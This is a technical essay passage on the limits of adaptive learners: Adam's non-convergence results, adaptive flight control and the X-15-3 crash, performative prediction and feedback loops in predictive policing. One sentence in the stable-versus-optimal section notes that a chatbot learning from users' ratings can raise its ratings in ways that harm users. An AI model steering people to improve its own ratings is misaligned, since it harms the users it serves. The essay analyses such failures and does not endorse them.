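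GPT-3, Llama 2 and DeepSeek-V3 were trained with β1 = 0.9 and β2 = 0.95, and the earlier model BERT with 0.9 and 0.999. At those settings the theorem still holds, but only where +1 and −1 are almost equally good, so choosing the wrong one makes little difference. Rare, very large slopes are more damaging. In the simulation with slopes of 1,010 and −10, the average regret at +1 is about 0.2, even with β2 at 0.99.

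### Fixing the problem first

These proofs fix β1 and β2 first, then choose losses that make Adam fail with those settings. In practice, engineers start with a problem and tune the settings to it. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) prove in *Adam Converges Without Any Modification On Update Rules* that Adam can converge when the settings are chosen this way. In the three-round example with C = 3 and β1 = 0, raising β2 above about 0.47 makes Adam drift towards −1.

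Their theorem concerns a fixed dataset split into n mini-batches, small groups of examples that each supply one gradient. If β2 is above a threshold that depends on the problem, and β1 < √β2, Adam with steps shrinking as 1/√t approaches points where the gradient of the overall loss is zero. It reaches them exactly if every mini-batch's gradient is also zero there. Otherwise it only gets within some distance of them, which shrinks as β2 approaches 1.

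Below the threshold, Adam can do worse than in the original counterexample. Zhang and colleagues give a problem in which the loss curves upwards for one mini-batch and downwards for all the others, while the average loss is a bowl with its minimum at zero. Here θ is not confined to an interval, and it grows without bound for a range of small β1 and β2, as do the loss and the gradient.

The theorem requires 1 − β2 to be at most on the order of 1/n⁵, where n is the number of mini-batches. For 1,000 mini-batches that is 10⁻¹⁵, far below the values used in practice, such as 0.05 or 0.001. Zhang and colleagues do not claim that the fifth power is necessary. The theorem's practical support comes from experiments in which they trained image classifiers with 2,500 combinations of β1 and β2. The results followed the same trend as the theorem. Training loss was low for almost every β1 when β2 was large,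 but errors were about 1.4 times as large in a region where both were small.

The threshold also rises with n, so smaller mini-batches need a larger β2. Zhang and colleagues cite a tuning study of a language model with 1.2 billion parameters in which the best β2 was 0.999 for batches of 64 and 0.95 for batches of 2,048. But their bound on convergence speed worsens as β2 approaches 1, and some language models train worse at 0.999 than at 0.95.

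Setting β2 high enough for the problem answers the counterexample when the dataset is fixed. But when a learner keeps updating on new data, the problem keeps changing. A β2 that was high enough last year may be too low once the large, informative gradients become rarer, and there is no obvious sign when this happens.

### What a short memory is good for

*Understanding Adam optimizer via Online Learning of Updates* (Ahn, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defends Adam's discounting of older gradients. It treats the update, rather than the parameters θ, as the thing to be learned. In each round the learner picks an update u and then incurs a loss of g × u, where g is the next gradient, so a good update points against that gradient.

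A classical method for such problems is follow-the-regularized-leader. It picks the u that would have done best on all the gradients so far, with a penalty on large values. For losses of the form g × u, this makes u proportional to minus the sum of past gradients. Ahn and colleagues scale it by the root of the summed squares and discount each gradient by a factor of β for every round since it arrived:

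u ∝ −Σ β^(t−s) g_s / √(Σ β^(2(t−s)) g_s²).

Up to a constant factor, this is Adam's update with β1 = β and β2 = β².

Discounting helps, for example, when the gradient is +1 for 1,000 rounds and −1 from then on. Without discounting, the sum of past gradients stays positive for nearly another 1,000 rounds, and the learner keeps moving the wrong way. With β = 0.9, the discounted sum changes sign after seven rounds. Ahn and colleagues prove a general version in terms of the dynamic regret of the updates. They construct losses for which the best sequence of updates changes very little in total, yet the undiscounted method has a regret of at least (T − 3)/2. With a well-chosen β, the discounted method's regret on such problems grows only as T^(2/3).

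This is consistent with the periodic counterexample because the well-chosen β depends on T and approaches 1 as the run gets longer. For a fixed β, the bound contains a term proportional to √(1 − β) × T, so it allows constant regret per round. A short memory helps the learner respond quickly to a lasting change, but it can bias the learner when nothing lasting has changed.

The theory gives only limited support for using Adam in a changing environment. It covers only the case in which both averages discount at the same rate, so a β1 of 0.9 would go with a β2 of 0.81, much lower than the values used in practice. When Ahn and colleagues apply the theory to training, the loss function is fixed and the gradients change because θ moves. In their experiment, each of 100 weights received a gradient only about once in 100 steps, and that gradient changed sign once the weight passed its best value.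 Plain gradient descent was slow, undiscounted Adam kept going past the best value, and discounted Adam did best. Ahn and colleagues did not bound the tracking error for a θ* that itself drifts.

### Language models

The settings used for GPT-3, Llama 2 and DeepSeek-V3 all satisfy β1 < √β2, so by the 2018 theorem there is some sequence of losses on which Adam fails with them. The theorem doesn't show that training on text produces such a sequence. These models trained well, and their loss functions are not convex, so neither Kingma and Ba's guarantee nor its refutation applies to them directly. The counterexample does show that Adam has no general guarantee of finding a good solution, however long it runs.

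*Non-convergence of Adam and other adaptive stochastic gradient descent optimization methods* (Dereich, Graeber and Jentzen, 2026) proves that Adam need not settle on any point if mini-batches stay bounded in size and step sizes do not shrink to zero. The theorem covers the training of deep networks whose best achievable loss is above zero. This failure is much milder than converging to the wrong end of an interval, because it is the noise present in any learner that uses a constant step size to keep tracking.

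The counterexample's pattern, a rare large gradient opposed by many small ones, has a counterpart in text. A language model gives every possible next word a score. For a rare word, the gradient lowers the score slightly each time the word is absent and raises it much more when the word appears. At the correct probability, these pushes cancel on average. If v, Adam's running average of squared gradients, rises with each appearance and falls back in between, Adam shrinks the rare upward push more than the frequent downward ones, and the model would underestimate the probability of rare words. Because the loss is curved, the score would stop at a biased value instead of running to an extreme.

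According to a 2025 theorem by Steffen Dereich, Thang Do and colleagues, which Heilman and Mohanty cite, Adam converges to the true minimum on a class of noisy bowl-shaped losses if and only if the data distribution is symmetric. This suggests that such a bias can also occur when losses are not straight lines. Yet Ahn and colleagues cite rare words as a likely reason Adam trains language models better than plain gradient descent, because Adam's division lengthens the steps of parameters that seldom receive a gradient. Large batches and a β2 close to 1 should keep most of that advantage while reducing the bias, because v then changes little between appearances of a word.

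## Adaptive flight control and the loss of the X-15-3

A controller reads a machine's sensors and sets its actuators, the parts that move it. An autopilot, for example, measures how fast an aircraft's nose is rising and moves the tail surfaces to correct it. The controller's gain sets how large a correction it makes for an error of a given size. The right gain changes during flight because the tail surfaces have almost no effect in thin air but a strong effect at high speed in dense air. An adaptive controller adjusts its own gain, or several such parameters, while the machine is running.

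Adam's parameters don't affect the losses in the three-slope example, but a controller's parameters affect the machine that supplies its data, so a bad setting can make the next error larger. Early designs largely ignored this. A timeline by the IEEE Control Systems Society (2021) begins with the MIT rule of the 1950s, which is gradient descent on the squared difference between the machine's actual and desired responses. Designs based on stability proofs came later.

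### A controller with one parameter

Control engineers call the machine the plant. Take a plant with one measured quantity x, which should be zero:

x' = u + d.

Here x' is the rate of change of x, u is the control signal, and d is a disturbance such as a steady crosswind. The controller sets u = −kx. The gain k is its only parameter, so it plays the part of θ, and it adapts by the rule

k' = x².

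The gain therefore rises for as long as there is any error. If d is zero, a short proof shows that this is safe. Pick any positive number c and define V = ½x² + ½(k − c)². Its rate of change is

V' = x(−kx) + (k − c)x² = −cx².

V never increases, so neither x nor k can grow without bound. V also cannot fall below zero, so x must shrink to zero. The mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov introduced this kind of argument, which relies on an energy-like quantity that never increases.

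A constant disturbance adds a term, giving V' = −cx² + dx. This is positive whenever x lies between 0 and d/c, so V can rise while the error is small, and the proof no longer limits k. In fact k has no limit. At any given gain, x settles where the control signal cancels the disturbance, at x = d/k. The adaptation rule then becomes k' = d²/k², and a gain that starts near zero grows as

k = (3d²t)^(1/3).

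This is called parameter drift, an unfortunate name here because no target is moving. The plant and the disturbance stay the same, and only the learner's setting drifts. Meanwhile the error d/k keeps shrinking, so the controller seems to improve steadily to anyone who watches only x.

Real controllers act late, because sensors, computers and actuators all take time. With a delay h, the correction at time t depends on x at time t − h. The loop is on the edge of instability when it can sustain an oscillation x = sin ωt of constant size. That happens when the delay is a quarter of a cycle, so that ωh = π/2, and the gain k equals ω. The limit is therefore

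k = π/(2h).

For h = 0.1, the limit is 15.7. With d = 1, the gain k reaches this limit at about t = 1,290, when the error has fallen to 0.064. Any small oscillation then grows, slowly at first. A larger oscillation raises k faster, and the rule never lowers it. Reducing the disturbance from 1 to 0.1 delays the failure by a factor of 100, and slower adaptation, with k' = ηx² and a small η, also delays it, but neither prevents it.

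### Rohrs's counterexample

By 1980, theorists had proofs of stability for a wide class of adaptive controllers. Charles Rohrs, then a doctoral student at MIT, and his colleagues showed that the proofs depended on assumptions that no physical machine satisfies. The final version of their paper, *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics* (Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues, 1985), followed several years of argument at conferences.

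The proofs required the designer to know the plant's relative degree, roughly the number of integrations between the control signal and the output. But every machine has fast dynamics that the designer's model leaves out, such as a flexing structure or a sluggish valve. In the counterexample, the designer believes that the plant is y' = −y + 2u. The true plant also passes the signal through a fast, heavily damped stage, so that in the transfer-function notation of control engineering it is

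2/(s + 1) × 229/(s² + 30s + 229).

The controller should make the output y respond to a command r as the reference model 3/(s + 3) would. It sets the control input u = k_y y + k_r r and adjusts both gains. If the designer's model were right, the ideal gains would be k_y = −1 and k_r = 1.5. The simulations start from k_y = −0.65 and k_r = 1.14, which keep the true plant stable.

| Command r | Disturbance in the measured output | Result |
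|---|---|---|
| 0.3 + 1.85 sin 16.1t | none | unstable |
| 0.3 + 2 sin 8t | none | no instability seen |
| 2 | 0.5 sin 16.1t | unstable |
| 2 | 0.5 sin 8t | output seems to settle, k_y drifts, then unstable |
| 0 | 3, constant | output settles for a long time, k_y drifts, then unstable |

At 16.1 radians per second, the true plant lags by half a cycle, so corrections arrive with the wrong sign and reinforce the error. To avoid this, a designer can keep such frequencies out of the command, but not out of the disturbances. A persistent sinusoidal disturbance of any frequency can also cause a second problem, parameter drift.

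The last row of the table is almost the same as the one-parameter example. When the command is zero, so is the reference model's output, and the rule for k_y reduces to k_y' = −e², where e is the measured error. The loop becomes unstable once k_y falls below about −17, according to a standard stability test on the true plant. By the same calculation as before, k_y reaches that value after about 800 time units under a constant disturbance of 3. Rohrs and colleagues also found the same scaling, with the time to instability inversely proportional to the square of the disturbance that remains in the output.

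Filtering the disturbance therefore delays failure but does not guarantee stability. The length of the delay also depends on the plant. With a less damped fast stage and a disturbance of only 0.1, the simulated system failed in about the same time as the original had with 0.5, because the gain did not have to drift as far.

An earlier report with the same title (Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues, 1983) had concluded that existing adaptive algorithms "cannot be considered as serious practical alternatives" to other methods. The 1985 version was milder and allowed for the use of adaptive algorithms where something else, such as a switch to a known stable backup, could guarantee stable control.

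### What the remedies guarantee and cost

Engineers responded with several changes to the adaptation rule. Three of them are easy to try on the one-parameter plant, with the delay of 0.1 and the stability limit of 15.7:

| Rule for k | Disturbance 1 | Disturbance 3 |
|---|---|---|
| k' = x² | passes the limit at about t = 1,290 | passes it at about t = 140 |
| Dead zone: no adaptation while x is within 0.1 of zero | k stops at 10 | k heads for 30 and passes the limit |
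| Projection: k may not exceed 10 | k stops at 10 | k stops at 10 |
| Leakage: k' = x² − 0.001k | k settles at 10 | k heads for 21 and passes the limit |

A dead zone stops the learner from adapting to errors that the disturbance alone could cause. If the designer knows how large the disturbance can get and sets the zone accordingly, the drift stops, but the controller will not adapt to remove errors up to the width of the zone. If the disturbance is larger than expected, the drift resumes.

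Projection keeps the parameters inside a range chosen in advance, just as the learner in the Adam counterexample stays between −1 and +1. The limits hold however large the disturbance is, but the designer has to know a range in which every setting is safe and at least one works. If the cap is too low, it could exclude the gain that an unstable plant needs. The error can also grow. For example, with the gain at its cap of 10, a disturbance of 3 leaves an error of 0.3.

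Leakage pulls the parameters back towards zero or another preferred value. It keeps k finite under any bounded disturbance, even if the bound is unknown, but a finite gain may still be too high for the delay. Leakage also reduces the gain when the plant still needs it. For the unstable plant x' = x + u with no disturbance or delay, the original rule drives x to zero and then holds k above 1. With leakage, k decays below 1, so x grows again and pushes k back up. After a series of these bursts, x settles at about 0.03 instead of zero.

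The other remedy changes the data rather than the learning rule. Karl Johan Åström, in a commentary printed after the 1985 paper, argued that the learner in the counterexample has to determine two parameters from data that can determine only one. With a constant command, the output is eventually correct whenever k_r + k_y = 0.5. The gains k_r = 1.5 and k_y = −1 satisfy this, but so do k_r = 20.5 and k_y = −20, which are far beyond the stability limit. A disturbance can therefore push the two gains apart along this line while the output stays almost correct.

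A sinusoidal command determines both gains, because the response has to match in size and timing. The general condition is persistent excitation. The parameters multiply a vector of signals w, which here contains y and r. These signals are persistently exciting if there are a window length T and a positive number α such that the average of (w·v)² over every window of length T is at least α for every unit vector v. No combination of parameters can then drift without affecting the response. Jin and colleagues needed a condition of this kind to bound the tracking error of their adaptive filter.

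Under persistent excitation, parameter errors shrink exponentially in the ideal case, and the system can tolerate some disturbance and modelling error. Rohrs and colleagues replied that the tolerable amount might be extremely small. They also noted that the inputs that destabilised their system counted as exciting by the usual measure. The excitation therefore has to be at low frequencies, where the model is accurate, and strong enough to outweigh excitation at other frequencies.

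In an aircraft, a constant probing signal causes small, unrequested manoeuvres. Åström suggested monitoring the excitation and, when it is too weak, either adding a probing signal or switching adaptation off. He summed this up as "don't fit a model to bad data". Probing would not help the one-parameter controller, because its rule raises the gain whenever x moves.

### The MH-96

An adaptive controller was involved in a fatal crash before any of this theory existed. The X-15 was a rocket plane that NASA and the US Air Force flew from 1959 to 1968. After a B-52 bomber released it at about 45,000 feet, the X-15 climbed under rocket power, coasted above most of the atmosphere, and glided back to land. At the top of this arc, the air was too thin for the tail surfaces to control the aircraft effectively, so small rockets called reaction controls turned it instead.

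The pilot could select the gains on two of the three X-15s. The third, the X-15-3, carried the MH-96, an adaptive system built by Honeywell. NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971) describes how it worked. A simple model turned the pilot's stick movement into a desired rate of rotation, with a lag of half a second in pitch and a third of a second in roll. The system multiplied the difference between the desired and actual rates by a gain and moved the control surfaces accordingly.

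A device called the gain changer set that gain. It filtered the control signal to pick out oscillations near the frequency at which the loop would first become unstable. It lowered the gain when these oscillations exceeded a preset level and raised it otherwise. This was meant to keep the gain at its critical value, the highest at which the loop remained stable, without measuring altitude or airspeed. The critical gain is the θ* of this learner. It drifts widely during each flight and falls steeply as the aircraft descends into dense air.

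The MH-96 flew 65 times, to altitudes of up to 354,200 feet, with only two persistent failures. In the simulator, it coped with changes in the aerodynamics that made the aircraft unflyable without it. Pilots considered the X-15-3 better than its fixed-gain sister aircraft outside the atmosphere and during re-entry. But NASA engineers Thompson and Welsh reported in *Flight Test Experience with Adaptive Control Systems* that pilots rated the aircraft about equally in most other phases of flight, and asked whether operational aircraft needed an adaptive system at all.

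The gain changer adjusted the gain according to the oscillation it detected at a monitored frequency. Turbulence, electrical noise and sharp stick movements all contain some oscillation at that frequency, so they drove the gain below the critical value. This was usually harmless, because even the minimum gain gave acceptable handling. Large, slow signals, however, saturated the electronics and masked the oscillation that should have lowered the gain, which then rose above the critical value.

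Two hardware limits made too high a gain dangerous. First, the control surfaces could not move faster than 26 degrees per second. When an oscillating command requires faster movement, the surface follows it in a sawtooth pattern, with a lag that approaches a quarter of a cycle as the command grows. In effect, the delay h increases with the size of the oscillation, which lowers the safe gain. Second, the same tail surfaces controlled both pitch and roll, so an oscillation in one could use up the movement that the other needed. According to NASA, this had briefly made the X-15-3 uncontrollable in roll on two earlier flights.

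Filters were another source of lag. High gains could make the tail structure vibrate, so the engineers added a deep notch filter to remove the vibration frequency from the signal. The filter delayed the rest of the signal enough to cause sustained oscillations, known as limit cycles. The engineers reached an acceptable compromise only after lowering the whole range of permitted gains.

### The flight of 15 November 1967

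Major Michael Adams flew the X-15-3 on its last flight, which had a planned peak altitude of 250,000 feet. *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*, by Barshi, Statler and Orr, reconstructs the flight second by second.

The aircraft left the B-52 at 10:30:07. One minute later, at about 90,000 feet, the motor of an experiment in a wingtip pod began to arc. The electrical disturbance lasted 2 minutes and 46 seconds and affected instruments, telemetry and the MH-96. Adams reported malfunction lights. As he rocked the wings in a planned manoeuvre, the nose began to drift slowly to the right.

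The reaction controls should have stopped it. But to save fuel, the MH-96 switched them on only when its average gain rose above 90 per cent of maximum, and off again when it fell below 60 per cent. The electrical noise kept lowering the gains. As Thompson and Welsh explain, the automatic reaction controls were therefore off for most of the flight above the atmosphere, and no light or dial showed this. Each time Adams was due to perform a task, the controls happened to have just come back on, so the aircraft responded.

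At 10:33:05 Adams switched to a separate stick that fired the reaction controls directly. He had set his main attitude instrument to the less common of its two modes, and he apparently misread it and turned the aircraft further from its flight path. Ground controllers, who had seen erratic telemetry and acknowledged the malfunction lights, told him at 10:33:25 that he was in "real good shape". By the time the X-15-3 had descended to about 240,000 feet, it was flying sideways, and it entered a spin at close to five times the speed of sound. Adams reported the spin at 10:34:01.

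The pilot came out of the spin at 10:34:30, after three revolutions, at around 120,000 feet and in a steep inverted dive. During the spin, his large commands and the fast rotation had masked the signal that lowers the gain, and all the gains had risen to their maximum. As the air got denser, the critical gain fell, but the gain changer did not lower the gains to match, as it should have.

At 10:34:37 the pitch loop began to oscillate. The tail surfaces swung through 20 degrees at their maximum rate of 26 degrees per second, completing a full cycle every 1.5 seconds. This left Adams with no effective control in pitch or roll. At 10:34:54 the aircraft began to break up. *The X-15 3-65 Accident* (Orr, Statler and Barshi, 2014) states that the accelerations incapacitated Adams, who died either in the break-up or when the wreckage hit the ground. According to *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15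 Flight 3-65 Accident* (Dennehy, Orr and colleagues, 2014), this is the only aerospace flight accident to have killed crew on a vehicle with an adaptive flight control system.

### A missing stability proof, or a chain of failures

Forty years later, Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky, researchers at MIT and Boeing, asked in *Adaptive Control and the NASA X-15 Program* whether a modern design would have saved the aircraft. They modeled the X-15 and its MH-96 controller and introduced a fault 80 seconds into the flight. The simulated aircraft drifted in heading, left its planned path near the top of its climb and went into a spinning dive, and the MH-96 model entered a limit cycle, a sustained oscillation. The researchers attributed the loss to a controller with no proof of stability.

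Dydek and colleagues then replaced the MH-96 with an adaptive design that had a stability guarantee. It combines two of the remedies above. Its parameters adapt freely up to a set size, beyond which leakage pulls them back. It also calculates how much of the error arises because an actuator has reached the end of its travel, and adapts only to the rest, so it does not keep raising its gains when the actuator can move no further. With the same fault, this controller completed the flight. They concluded that with such a controller all of the roughly 200 X-15 flights would have been safe, "without a single exception". *Adaptive Control and the NASA X-15-3 Flight Revisited* (Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky, 2010) developed the argument further and won an award from the IEEE Control Systems Society.

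The simulated accident differs from the real one in several ways:

| | Flight | Simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Fault | temporary electrical noise, which lowered the gains | right tail surface loses 80 per cent of its effect |
| Reaction controls | off for most of the time above the atmosphere | not among the four control inputs |
| Pilot | misread an instrument, later recovered from the spin | a fixed controller following the planned path, no recovery |
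| Actuator limit in the final oscillation | 26 degrees per second | travel of ±30 degrees, no rate limit described |

Dydek and colleagues acknowledge some of these gaps. They say they worked from the radio transcript because recorded data from the crash were not available, though Thompson and Welsh had published a chart of the gains and surface movements in 1970. The most important gap concerns the actuator limit. The proof they rely on covers surfaces that reach the end of their travel, but the X-15's surfaces had reached their maximum speed. That proof, given by Jang, Annaswamy and Lavretsky in *Adaptive control of time-varying systems with gain-scheduling*, also guarantees bounded behaviour only if the commands vary slowly enough, which is hard to assume of a pilot in a hypersonic spin.

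It is also unclear how much adaptation contributed to the simulated rescue. The new controller measured more quantities than the MH-96, accounted for how pitch, roll and yaw affect each other, and had a well-designed fixed controller underneath, with gains calculated at ten points along the flight. The paper shows how the full system handled the fault but not how the fixed controller would have handled it alone, which might have been nearly as well. The simulation covered only one fault on one flight path, which is too little evidence to support a claim about 200 flights.

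NASA's 2014 review used reconstructed flight data. In a 2017 follow-up paper, Orr and Dennehy concluded that adaptation was not a causal factor in the final oscillation, and attributed it to the structural filters combined with actuator saturation. This is plausible because, according to the 1971 report, the engineers had met both problems on the ground. A fixed-gain loop with the same filters, rate limit and high gain would have oscillated too.

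A fixed-gain loop with the same filters, rate limit and high gain would also have gone into the final oscillation, and Thompson and Welsh wrote that faster actuators would have avoided the problem. But the gain changer had set the gain that high, and the filter had to be so deep because the adaptive system used much larger gains than the fixed one. Thompson and Welsh concluded in 1970 that the loss had several causes, yet "the adaptive feature cannot be absolved".

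Both sides hold that the MH-96 contributed to the loss, and they differ mainly on what would have saved the aircraft. Dydek and colleagues propose a better adaptive controller, while Barshi and colleagues point to aborting the mission at the first clear signs of malfunction, or switching the MH-96 off. The 1970 account, based on data from the flight, explains why the gain was at its maximum in thickening air more convincingly than the lack of a stability proof does. The learner lost the signal it depended on and kept a gain that had been suitable a minute earlier, even as the safe gain changed.

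The crash is therefore a poor example of the slow parameter drift in Rohrs's counterexample, although writers on adaptive control often mention the two together. The MH-96's gain reached its maximum within seconds. Capping a parameter in this way is a form of projection, and a fixed cap protects a machine only while the safe range does not change. The MH-96's cap was safe at 200,000 feet but unsafe at 100,000.

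### Adaptive flight control since

The IEEE Control Systems Society describes adaptive control as widely used in industry, with renewed interest in aerospace. It is harder to use on aircraft because engineers have to show in advance that a flight controller is safe. For fixed linear controllers, they calculate margins, meaning how much the gain could rise, or how much extra lag the loop could take, before it became unstable. *Guaranteed Margins and Performance for an Adaptive Flight Control System* (Dydek, 2007) said the chief practical obstacle to using adaptive systems was the lack of such margins. Margins are hardest to calculate while the controller's parameters are changing, which is also when the aircraft is most likely to meet large disturbances.

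Designers now commonly use a fixed controller for most of the control and add a bounded adaptive correction, as in the redesigned X-15 system. NASA has tested similar adaptive controllers on a modified F/A-18 fighter with simulated damage to its control surfaces. It also chose an adaptive system for its Space Launch System, the rocket of the Artemis Moon missions. According to NASA's *50 Years Later, the X-15 Is Still a Platform for Knowledge*, that system borrows concepts from the X-15, and NASA chose it while acknowledging that the MH-96 had contributed to the 1967 crash. Orr, the technical lead of the 2014 review, is also a flight control specialist for the rocket, according to Orr's lecture *NASA's First Hypersonic Research Aircraft*.

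Theory has since filled some of the gaps that Rohrs and the X-15 exposed. In *Trustable Autonomous Systems Using Adaptive Control*, Matsutani, Annaswamy and colleagues prove that a smooth form of projection makes an adaptive controller robust to unmodelled dynamics from any starting state. The proof requires a linear, unchanging plant whose whole state the controller can measure, so it does not cover an aircraft crossing from near-vacuum into dense air. *Adaptive Flight Control in the Presence of Limits on Magnitude and Rate* (2019) gives a stability guarantee for control surfaces with hard limits on both how far and how fast they can move, the case that the redesigned X-15 controller did not cover.

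Another approach supervises the adaptation rule without changing it. In Rosa, Shamma and colleagues' *Stability Overlay for Adaptive Control Laws Applied to Linear Time-Invariant Systems*, the adaptive algorithm selects a controller, and a second algorithm uses that controller's recent record to determine whether to apply it to the plant. Athans, one of Rohrs's co-authors, also co-wrote this paper, and its method resembles the "safety nets" called for in the 1985 paper. The overlay handles stability separately from performance, much as a safety constraint does for a learned controller.

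Rate limits remain a problem even in controllers that do not adapt. Marino and Sodja (2026), in *Nonlinear effects of actuator rate and acceleration limits on closed-loop systems*, describe the combined effect of limits on an actuator's speed and acceleration as largely unexplored, although either limit can destabilise a control loop.

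## Retraining on data that the model itself has changed

An adaptive controller changes its own data through the machine it controls, and a predictive model can do the same through the people who act on its predictions. In the earlier example, a lender's high quotes make default more likely. *Performative Prediction*, by Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, formalizes this self-caused drift, writing D(θ) for the distribution of data that appears once the model θ is in use. Retraining fits a new model to D(θ), puts it into use, and repeats with the resulting data.

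### When retraining converges

The outcome depends on how much the data change when the model changes. The data have sensitivity ε if replacing one model with another moves their distribution by at most ε times the distance between the two models. Perdomo and colleagues measure this movement by the earth mover's distance. If each distribution is a heap of sand, this is the average distance the sand must travel to turn one heap into the other by the most efficient plan.

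Their main theorem assumes that the loss has curvature of at least μ, and that its gradient changes by at most L times any movement of the parameters or the data. If ε is below μ/L, retraining converges to a single performatively stable point from any starting model. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner give a short version of the proof in a survey also titled *Performative Prediction*. Write G(θ) for the model that retraining produces when θ is in use, and compare two models θ and φ:

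1. Replacing φ with θ moves the data by at most ε‖θ − φ‖.
2. The average gradient at any given setting therefore changes by at most εL‖θ − φ‖.
3. At G(φ), the average gradient on φ's data is zero, because G(φ) is the best fit to those data. On θ's data, the gradient at G(φ) is therefore at most εL‖θ − φ‖.
4. Because the curvature is at least μ, a setting at distance r from the best fit has a gradient of at least μr. Hence G(φ) is within (εL/μ)‖θ − φ‖ of G(θ).

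Each round of retraining thus multiplies the distance between any two models by at most εL/μ. If this factor is below 1, the model changes less with each round and converges to a point that retraining leaves unchanged. There can be only one such point, since retraining would bring any two closer together. Reducing the initial error a thousandfold takes ten retrainings with a factor of 0.5 and 66 with a factor of 0.9.

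For the simplest case, let θ be a prediction of an average, and let the true average be m + εθ once the prediction is public. With the loss ½(z − θ)² for each outcome z, both μ and L are 1, and retraining gives

θ ← m + εθ.

The stable point is m/(1 − ε), and each retraining multiplies the distance from it by ε. With m = 1 and a start at zero:

| ε | Successive models | Stable point | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
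| 0.5 | 0, 1, 1.5, 1.75 | 2 | converges from one side |
| −0.5 | 0, 1, 0.5, 0.75 | 0.67 | overshoots, but converges |
| 1 | 0, 1, 2, 3 | none | grows steadily |
| 1.5 | 0, 1, 2.5, 4.75 | −2 | runs away |
| −1 | 0, 1, 0, 1 | 0.5 | swings for ever |
| −1.5 | 0, 1, −0.5, 1.75 | 0.4 | swings ever wider |

A positive ε describes self-fulfilling predictions, such as a video that gets more views because the platform expects it to be popular. A negative ε describes self-defeating ones, as in the earlier navigation example.

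Smaller updates can stop only the divergence that oscillates. If the learner takes a gradient step of size η instead of refitting completely, the multiplier is 1 − η(1 − ε). For ε = −1.5, the learner converges at any step size below 0.8. For ε above 1, the multiplier exceeds 1 at every step size, so smaller steps only slow the divergence.

Self-fulfilling predictions also make external drift harder to follow. If m rises by v between retrainings, the stable point rises by v/(1 − ε), and the model lags behind it by v/(1 − ε)². At ε = 0.9, the lag is 100v.

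Perdomo and colleagues also show that retraining can fail if any one of the theorem's conditions does not hold. In one example, the loss is yθ, with θ between −1 and 1, and the data respond very weakly to the model, with y = 0.001θ. This loss has no curvature, so the best fit is always at one end of the range. A positive θ makes y positive, so the next fit is −1. That makes y negative, so the following fit is +1. Retraining therefore jumps between the two ends, however weak the response.

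There may be no stable point if the outcome jumps as the prediction changes. Suppose the outcome is 0 whenever the prediction is at least ½, and 1 whenever it is lower. No prediction then matches the outcome it causes, and retraining alternates between 0 and 1. In 1954 the economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, proved that some public forecast will come true if outcomes lie in a bounded range and depend continuously on the forecast. Cutoffs break this continuity. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) gives the example of schools that offer extra help to students whose predicted chance of graduating falls below a threshold. In Wisconsin, graduation rates jump at that threshold.

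Neural networks break the curvature condition because their loss is not convex in the parameters. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (Mofakhami, Mitliagkas and Gidel, 2023) instead assumes that the data respond to a model's predictions, and requires the loss to be curved only in those predictions. Squared error meets this condition for any network. If the data respond weakly enough, retraining converges to, or close to, a single set of predictions. But the approach needs a stricter limit on how the data change, which rules out any model that makes some kinds of example disappear.

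### A stable model can be a bad one

A stable model is the best fit to the data it produces, but another model might do better on the data that it would produce. Perdomo and colleagues call a model performatively optimal if its loss is the lowest once each model is judged on its own data. They illustrate the difference with a biased coin. A feature X is either +1 or −1, the model predicts heads with probability ½ + θX, and the true probability is ½ + aX + εθX. With squared error, the stable point is a/(1 − ε) and the optimum is a/(1 − 2ε). For a = 0.2 and ε = 0.2:

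| Model | θ | Predicted heads, X = +1 | Actual heads, X = +1 | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | 0.25 | 75% | 75% | 0.1875 |
| Optimal | 0.33 | 83% | 77% | 0.1833 |

The optimal model's predictions are exaggerated, which pushes outcomes towards the extremes, where they are easier to predict. This gain in predictability outweighs the error from exaggerating. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call this steering, as opposed to learning. If heads stood for defaulting on a loan, the optimal model would overstate the risk of one group of applicants and cause extra defaults among them. A chatbot that learns from its users' ratings can also raise its ratings in ways that harm them.

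In the coin example the two models are close together, and Perdomo and colleagues bound the distance between them by a multiple of ε/μ. But they show that the loss after deployment can curve downwards even when retraining converges, and then a stable point can be very bad. Suppose a shop gives a product a share θ of a shelf, between 0 and 1. The product earns z per unit of space, and the space costs ½θ², so the profit is zθ − ½θ². Shoppers buy what they notice, so z = 0.8θ.

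Each retraining treats z as fixed and sets θ equal to it. If the shelf starts full, θ goes from 1 to 0.8 to 0.64 and on toward zero. The actual profit is 0.3θ², which is highest with a full shelf and zero at the stable point, so retraining converges to the worst setting. The mistake never shows up in the sales data, because at every stage a smaller share looks optimal given those data. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable points to echo chambers for this reason.

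### Predictive policing

Predictive policing software uses past crime records to decide where to send patrols, and patrols add to those records. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models this process with an urn of coloured balls. One officer covers two areas, A and B, and the urn holds one ball for each recorded crime, red for A and black for B. Each day the officer draws a ball, puts it back, and goes to the area it indicates. If the officer sees a crime there, they add another ball of the same colour. No one records crimes in the other area that day.

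Some of the assumptions favour the software, namely that officers discover crime in each area at its true rate and that these rates stay constant. The aim is for each area's share of patrols to match its share of crime.

If both areas have the same crime rate, the long-run share of patrols in A is a random draw from a beta distribution whose parameters are the starting numbers of balls. Starting with one ball of each colour makes every share from 0 to 100 per cent equally likely. Starting with 20 red balls and 10 black ones makes A's expected long-run share two-thirds, so an imbalance in the old records persists even though the crime rates are equal.

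If the rates differ at all, even at 10 per cent in A and 11 per cent in B, the area with the higher rate eventually gets all the patrols, with probability 1. Each area's expected number of new balls is proportional to its current share of balls times its crime rate, so B's total grows faster in percentage terms however the balls are split.

The theorem doesn't give the speed, which can be extremely low. If the starting numbers are equal and large enough for chance to average out, B's share reaches 90 per cent only after B's number of balls has grown about 31 billion-fold. The urn changes more and more slowly, like a learner with step size 1/n.

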